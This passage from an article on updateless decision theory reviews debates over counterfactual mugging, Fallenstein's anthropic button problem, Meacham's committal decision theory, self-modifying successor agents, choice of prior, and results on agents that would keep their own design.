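| Humanity flourishes, Omega errs | 0.5% | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Humanity is extinct, Omega predicts correctly | 49.5% | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity is extinct, Omega errs | 0.5% | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

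Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, with U(π, w) as before. Let M(π, w) be 1 if the person who has to decide exists in that world under that policy, and 0 otherwise. In this problem, that person is the version of you holding the button. Each of the following rules picks the policy with the highest score:

- **Updateless rule:** Σ P(w) × U(π, w)
- **Naive Bayesian rule:** Σ P(w) × M(π, w) × U(π, w) ÷ Σ P(w) × M(π, w)
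- **Pseudo-Bayesian rule:** Σ P(w) × M(π, w) × U(π, w)

The updateless rule counts all four worlds. The naive Bayesian rule discards the worlds in which you would not be holding the button, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The pseudo-Bayesian rule keeps the prior probabilities but gives those worlds a utility of zero, as if you did not care what happened in them.

| Rule | Press | Do not press | Recommendation |
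|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | 499.5 | 500 | Do not press |
| Naive Bayesian | 989 | 10 | Press |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | 494.5 | 5 | Press |

Under the naive rule, a person who presses can be 99% sure that humanity is flourishing, because otherwise Omega would probably not have given them the button. A person who does not press can be 99% sure that humanity is extinct. The rule counts this difference as a benefit of pressing, although humanity's fate is the same under both policies in every row of the table of worlds. Fallenstein described this as believing that Omega has given you "anthropic superpowers" to save the world. With these values, the naive rule recommends pressing as long as Omega's error rate is below 49.95%, so the mistake does not depend on Omega being nearly infallible.

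One commenter still thought pressing the button was right, for the same reason that one should take a single box in Newcomb's problem. Another replied that you should ask which policy you would commit to before the story begins. Committing to take one box leads Omega to fill it, but committing to press the button benefits no one.

Fallenstein also considered whether a better way of updating could avoid the mistake. One option is to discard a world only if you would not exist in it under *any* policy. This rule would discard none of the four worlds here and give the right answer. But Fallenstein thought it ad hoc, because its result could depend on which actions we list as available.

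The pseudo-Bayesian rule seemed more principled. It agrees with ordinary updating whenever your policy does not affect whether you exist, because the sum that the naive rule divides by is then the same for every policy. In the button problem, your policy does affect which worlds contain you, but the sum is still ½ either way, so the pseudo-Bayesian scores are half the naive ones and the recommendation is the same.

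A commenter on *SUDT* had defended the idea behind this rule, arguing that someone who cares only about the world they inhabit will ask for the friendly AI when the coin lands heads, and that no decision theory shows they are wrong to care only about that world. Fallenstein agreed that a decision theory takes values as given and that a person with those values should choose the friendly AI, but doubted that people have such values. Fallenstein imagined being an l-zombie who could influence the real world and found that "I definitely don't completely stop caring". In the button problem, having such values would mean not caring at all about someone who was exactly like you until five seconds ago, when Omega did not hand them a button.

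If the rule is only a mathematical device for updating, it has a different fault, which is that adding the same amount to every utility can change a decision when it never should. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button, and suppose the world with the agent in it is worth 5. The rule fixes the value of not existing at zero, so pressing scores 5, not pressing scores 0, and the agent presses. If 10 is subtracted from every utility, pressing scores −5 but not pressing still scores 0, so the agent doesn't press. Fallenstein could find nothing in ordinary updating that corresponds to this fixed value, and concluded that in general "trying to update is just hopeless".

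### Caring less about other worlds

As a compromise, Dai replied that someone might care less about worlds in which they do not exist, but still care about them to some degree. Suppose the prize in a counterfactual mugging is $101 and the payment is still $100. A fully updateless agent pays, for an expected gain of 50 cents. An agent that gives the other world a weight of c, relative to its own, pays only if 101c is greater than 100, so it refuses if c is even slightly below 0.99. With the usual prize of $10,000, it pays for any c above 0.01.

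This compromise still has the button problem if the discount applies to everything in the other worlds. With the values above, a weight of 0.99 gives pressing a score of 499.45 and not pressing 495.05, so even someone who cares almost equally about all four worlds will press. Dai's other suggestion, which does better, was that a person's values might have two parts: a concern for oneself, which changes with observation, and a concern for others, which does not. If humanity's survival belongs to the concern for others, it gives no reason to press, and what you would lose by pressing is a reason not to.

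Dai was worried about selfishness more generally. If someone copies a UDT agent, each copy cares equally about both, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human would care more about itself. He thought that until we understand whether selfishness is a mistake, it is hard to argue that UDT must be right about the counterfactual mugging. He was still undecided years later, when he commented on *in defense of anthropically updating edt*. People might freeze their current selfish values, rewind them to some earlier state, or keep a decision theory that looks irrational because they value not being too alien. Freezing selfish values would resemble Fallenstein's 2010 proposal.

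Another commenter, crediting Lauro Langosco, questioned the 2010 reasoning on different grounds. The February post had restated the Alpha Centauri case with a sky that Omega would have turned green, and the commenter imagined an agent whose commitment also covers logical facts. The agent has always known that the sky is blue, but not what a blue sky implies. When Omega explains the connection, the agent does not update on the explanation, so knowing the sky's colour makes no difference. The commenter nevertheless concluded that the agent should refuse to pay, because refusing would change only the situation in which Omega makes its demand, not humanity's chances. That is true of the button, but in the 1/1,000 coin problem the agent's policy does change humanity's chances, so the conclusion does not obviously carry over. The comment still shows that a commitment must specify which logical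 facts and which observations the agent may use.

In 2014 Fallenstein still found the argument from self-modification compelling, but no longer thought that when an agent rewrites itself limits which bets it should honour. The later reasoning implies that an agent should pay even if it already knew it had lost the bet when it rewrote itself, or never had a chance to rewrite itself.

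## Later debate over whether a reason to commit is a reason to act

Fallenstein's 2014 retraction concerned which bets an updateless agent should honour. It left open whether a good reason to become an agent that pays is also a good reason to pay. Many philosophers think it is not, because a person can benefit from becoming someone who acts irrationally.

### Desirable dispositions and rational acts

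The philosopher Richard Chappell raised this objection on LessWrong in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010), four months after Fallenstein's 2010 post but not in reply to it. He argued against the idea, which he attributed to Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Gauthier, that it is rational to act on whatever dispositions you would wish to have. In his example, a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who reasons above a certain standard. You would be better off falling below the standard, but your reasoning would still be bad.

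Chappell's main example adapts a story by Derek Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, and later takes a pill that visibly disposes him to ignore all threats. The next day Tom leaves him alone. Then a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten Joe again, Joe ignores him, and the bomb goes off. Chappell thinks that Joe was right to take the pill but that ignoring the final threat was still disastrously foolish.

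Chappell had drawn the distinction a year earlier on his blog, in *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009). A disposition is "desirable" if having it benefits you overall, and "rationality-enhancing" if it benefits you through the actions it leads to. Other people may reward or harm you simply for having a disposition, so a disposition can be desirable without improving your actions.

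In the counterfactual mugging, the expected gain of $4,950 comes from being disposed to pay, not from handing over the $100. On Chappell's view, Fallenstein's calculation would therefore show that you should want to be disposed to pay, but not that paying is rational. Fallenstein had conceded something close to this in 2010: that paying is not ideal given what you know when asked to pay.

A commenter answered Chappell that UDT is designed for situations where the world responds to what you would do, not to how you reach the decision. The demon punishes a way of thinking, so losing to it doesn't count against a decision theory. This reply doesn't cover Joe's case, because Tom responds to what Joe would do if threatened, just as Omega responds to what you would do if asked for $100. A defender of UDT has to say that ignoring threats was the right policy if Tom's glitches are rare enough, and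 that Joe should stick to it even when a glitch occurs.

Another commenter, who preferred standard game theory, thought that Joe only needs Tom to *believe* that he will ignore threats. Joe has to actually acquire that disposition because Tom can tell when he is bluffing. The commenter suspected that LessWrong's interest in such cases came from imagining AI programs that can read each other's source code, and such programs could not bluff.

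### Theories that their users would abandon

Causal decision theorists use the same objection to explain why they do badly in Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, they take both boxes and typically leave with $1,000, because the $1,000,000 prize is reserved for people whom the predictor expects to take only one. They say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, found this reply weak because it shows that their position is consistent but gives nobody else a reason to agree that taking one box is irrational.

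Meacham was also dissatisfied with the suggestion that the agent is at fault rather than the theory. In Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time. She values each piece at its size, but loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece leaves her better off by its size. So she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost 1.

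In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed such cases and concluded that nothing is wrong with standard decision theory and that Eve merely lacks a useful ability. Meacham replied that this shows only that she would have done better in a different situation. She would do better in her actual situation if she followed the rule of doing what she would have bound herself to do, had she been able to.

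He called this committal decision theory. Let c₀ and u₀ be the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and let S be a complete strategy. The agent acts on the strategy that maximises

Σ c₀(w : S) × u₀(w)

where c₀(w : S) is the initial probability of world w on the supposition that the agent follows S. This supposition can be evidential or causal. The formula is close to UDT's, and the agent need never have made any actual commitment.

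Some readers had asked Meacham why an agent should not go by its current beliefs. He answered that if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory prescribes, they were assuming what is in dispute, and that we should judge the rule by its verdicts. He admitted that some of these are odd. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Under the rule she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

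Meacham also explained why it counts against a theory if its users would abandon it. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, he called a rule self-recommending when the strategy its followers carry out is among the best by the rule's own standard. If a rule lacks this property, its own standard favors a different strategy from the one it leads people to follow. Some failures are harmless, however. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before betting on it, has reason to want a different rule for the future whatever rule they use now. Meacham set aside cases of forgetting, changing values and weak will, and found that causal and evidential decision theory still fail the test.

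A commenter on Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* drew the stronger conclusion that reflective consistency forces *full* updatelessness, and that studying any other theory is a waste of time because an AI would not keep it for long. The commenter inferred this from the fact that ordinary expected utility theory recommends accepting an offer today to become an agent that will pay in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging. By Fallenstein's 2010 reasoning, though, such an offer has value only for bets the agent does not yet know it has lost.

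### Son of X and Newcomb's problem

"Son of X" is what an agent that uses theory X would turn itself into. Julian Stastny's 2023 *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* shows that two agents who start with different theories can turn themselves into different things, even if they change on the same day with the same beliefs.

Suppose a causal decision theorist can rewrite itself on Monday and will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. If the predictor has already acted by Monday, let q be the probability the theorist assigns that day to the large prize being in the box.

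| When the predictor acts | Successor takes one box | Successor takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, after the change | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Sunday, before the change | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The agent builds a successor that checks when the prediction was made. The successor takes one box if the prediction was made on Tuesday, when the agent can still influence it, and both boxes if it was made on Sunday, when the agent can't influence it and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this on Sunday, so the successor will then find only $1,000. Meacham had made the same point about a causal decision theorist who can bind herself, but whose choice the predictor foresaw before she was born.

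An evidential decision theorist counts its own rewriting as evidence about Sunday's prediction. If it builds a successor that takes one box, the predictor probably expected that. It therefore builds a successor that takes one box in both rows.

Stastny describes the same split in the counterfactual mugging. If Omega made its prediction before the agent modified itself, the causal theorist's successor refuses to pay, while the evidential theorist's successor can still have a reason to pay. A causal theorist who commits on Monday to pay loses ½ × $100 = $50 in expectation and gains nothing, because nothing done on Monday can change a prediction made on Sunday. Fallenstein's rule depends on when the agent learned how the coin landed, but for a causal decision theorist it also matters when Omega made its prediction. A fully updateless agent pays whether the prediction came before or after the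 modification. Self-modification alone therefore leads to something weaker than UDT, and how much weaker depends on the decision theory the agent starts with.

None of these successors helps someone who meets Omega before having a chance to change. Stastny describes such a person as "born into" the problem and considers other reasons they might have for acting as UDT advises.

Someone who loses the coin toss might care about what happens in the world where the coin landed the other way. This can motivate someone born into the problem, as long as they think it likely enough that a counterpart was born into the winning side. This motive does not extend easily to bets on mathematical facts. Once you know you have lost a bet on the trillionth digit of pi, there is no possible world in which Omega pays you for that digit, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to care about impossible worlds.

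Someone asked to pay might suspect that they are a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. In that case paying could cause the real person to receive the reward, which even a causal decision theorist can accept as a reason to pay. But Omega would then be telling the simulated person something false about the coin toss, and the problem stipulates that Omega is honest. Omega could also simulate someone who reasons like the real person but has different aims. If the real person wants as many paperclips as possible, the simulated version might want staplers, and a causal decision theorist in its place would have no reason to help the real person.

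They might instead reject every theory that updates. Stastny thinks the case for this option rests mostly on the trouble that updating theories have with anthropic reasoning, where Fallenstein had also found fault with updating, using the button problem. Overall, Stastny thinks successor theories are fairly unproblematic but cannot justify ignoring facts that an agent already knew when it changed.

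### Which prior to keep

Fallenstein's rule that the agent should keep the prior it had at the moment of change came up again in March 2024, in the comments on Anthony DiGiovanni's LessWrong post defending anthropic updating. DiGiovanni recommended the rule without attributing it to Fallenstein. Dai replied that the rule would be obvious for an agent that runs a definite decision theory, but that people are guided by ideas, which they can revise.

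Dai imagined someone unsure about updatelessness who resolves that, if they ever become convinced of it, they will adopt it with respect to the prior they had when they made the resolution. Once convinced, they could reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen had they known about the subject. Since they failed to do so only by historical accident, Dai asked why they should not act as though they had. DiGiovanni answered that not acting this way looks like a mistake only from the viewpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, which the person has no reason to take up. This gives them a reason not to go back to the prior they had at fifteen, but the date whose prior they use is still arbitrary.

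In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, which other LessWrong writers were citing by May 2018, Demski approaches the choice of prior by asking who benefits. A case is "all-upside" if choosing from an earlier point of view makes the agent better off in its actual situation. An example is Agent Simulates Predictor, in which an agent that can work out what the predictor did is better off not using that ability. The counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and whether they outweigh the loss depends entirely on the prior.

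Demski thought that mixed-upside reasoning is hard to apply when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose Omega's bet depends on whether some large number is prime. The agent should know enough to understand the bet, but not so much that it already knows it has lost. Many quick tests can raise or lower the agent's estimate of the probability that the number is prime, and there is no obvious point at which it should stop applying them.

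A commenter proposed turning the argument from self-modification into a procedure in which the agent thinks for a short, fixed time, chooses the successor program that then looks best, and runs it from then on. Demski objected that the agent would be choosing its permanent policy using beliefs that could be quite bad after so little thought. An agent that commits later chooses more wisely, but by then it may have learned things that make it refuse bets it would earlier have wanted to accept.

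Another suggestion was to use Omega's uncertainty in place of the agent's own. Demski replied that the main purpose of UDT is reflective consistency. An agent that follows the best policy according to its own prior has no reason to change, whereas one that uses Omega's prior might give up $10 for the sake of a world that only Omega considered likely.

*Open-minded updatelessness* considers another way a prior can be bad, which is that the agent may never have thought of some possibility. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who predicts her policy and picks the best response, so he swerves if she would dare no matter what. But he might instead be "crazy" and dare regardless.

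Suppose Alice gets 3 if she dares and he swerves, 1 if she swerves and he dares, and −7 if they crash. Let p be her prior probability that he is crazy. The policies compare as follows:

- Always dare: 3 × (1 − p) − 7 × p = 3 − 10p
- Swerve if he dares: 1

Always daring is the better policy as long as p, the prior probability of a crazy opponent, is below 20%. Suppose Alice commits to it before she has considered that her opponent might be crazy, and the idea occurs to her only after he dares. A closed-minded agent would still follow the plan, while an open-minded one would ask what probability it *should* have given to a crazy opponent at the start and follow the best policy under that corrected prior. If an open-minded Alice decides that p should have been 30%, she swerves. This differs from ordinary updating because she doesn't treat his daring as evidence for a higher p.

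If a sane opponent foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve, he will dare, and she will get 1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 3. No version of the theory can both be immune to this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by the corrected prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* favours the corrected prior. Fallenstein had warned that an agent free to choose a new prior whenever it was convenient would be updating. Open-mindedness allows a narrower exception, but even this can leave the agent worse off, as in Alice's case.

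An agent can also be updateless about some kinds of information and not others. Learning a digit of pi might spoil a bet with Omega but be useful for something else, so the agent has to weigh the uses of knowing it against the bargains it would lose. Updating on nothing removes the conflict between earlier and later plans, but it leaves the agent permanently committed to any errors in its prior.

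### Proofs about agents that would keep their own design

For years writers on UDT assumed that an updateless agent would have no reason to rewrite itself, but nobody had published a proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) gave some first results in *Understanding Trust*, which they describe as sketches. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to change it. In their view, a decision theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent".

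Their simplest theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, such as a robot taking a soldering iron to its own circuits, there is another in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then behaves just as the modified agent would have. The two policies therefore have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Chappell's demon would violate the fairness assumption because it punishes people for how they think.

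Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes everything the agent will ever do, leaving no later decision for it to trust. They turn instead to Dai's original version of UDT, which picks one response at a time but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red and may end up with $5 instead of $10, so it would have good reason to rewrite itself.

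The theorem for this version has to assume that there are no such traps. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and that the agent knows how good its later choices will be without knowing what they are. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

The simple theorem holds for any prior. If the world is fair, it applies both to an agent that keeps the prior it had when it modified itself and to one that reasons from before the universe began. The fact that an agent is content with its own design therefore does not show which of the two Fallenstein should have recommended.

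*Understanding Trust* also shows that an old prior need not make an agent's decisions much worse. In its example, Omega picks a coin whose bias could be anything, lets an updateless agent watch some practice tosses, and then runs a mugging in which the agent pays $10 on heads to win $100 on tails. If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing *those* practice tosses, the agent also takes them into account and pays only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega bases the reward on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent pays regardless of what it saw. It behaves as though it had updated except where it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, whose early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, but have not proved it. An earlier attempt by Demski and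 Martín Soto to define UDT for such agents did not produce a proof either.

### Separate selves and commitment theory

DiGiovanni has since argued against requiring an agent's plans to be consistent over time. The argument draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you today and you tomorrow as different decision-makers who happen to share most of their values. Two people can each act sensibly and still produce a bad result together. DiGiovanni thinks the same is true of your earlier and later selves, so the later self has no duty to choose an act that looked best only on the earlier self's information.

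DiGiovanni is answering Joe Carlsmith, another writer on decision theory, rather than Fallenstein. Carlsmith discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which you are stranded in a desert and a driver who predicts people accurately will take you to the city only if you will pay on arrival. Carlsmith would gladly rig a bomb to force himself to pay, and asks why he should not just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni compares this to a case where your mother meets you both in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She cares about your survival as much as you do, but you have already survived. A defender of UDT can reply that the driver never made a prediction about your mother, so you would have reached the city even if she were the kind of person who refuses, but not if you were.

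This argument doesn't undermine the case for self-modification. DiGiovanni agrees that you should bind your later self if you really can, and that it may even be worth convincing yourself that updatelessness is rational. But *intending* to pay doesn't bind you, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. If rewriting an AI's code fixes what it will do, it has no decision to make when Omega asks for the money, so Chappell's objection doesn't apply. A person who has only resolved to pay still has to choose, and on DiGiovanni's view may be giving up $100 without ever having had the benefit of a real commitment. DiGiovanni also objects to updateless arguments in cases where no earlier self existed who could have wanted to make a binding commitment. Fallenstein made a similar distinction in 2010 but abandoned it in 2014 after considering l-zombies.

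Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that you should commit to paying if you can, so some of the remaining disagreement may be about the word "rational". In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes treating the subject as something other than decision theory. Schmied attributes the puzzles to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with your past self, and hopes that people who find UDT's advice absurd will accept it more easily in this form.

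A causal decision theorist could then agree that paying Omega is a bad choice by the standards of decision theory and still see a reason to pay. But the past self need not have existed. A reader suggested imagining the commitments you would most want from behind a veil of ignorance, and then sticking to them. Schmied said that he preferred roughly this framing, and that commitment theory is basically updatelessness under another description. Anyone who adopts this framing still has to decide how much the person behind the veil knows.
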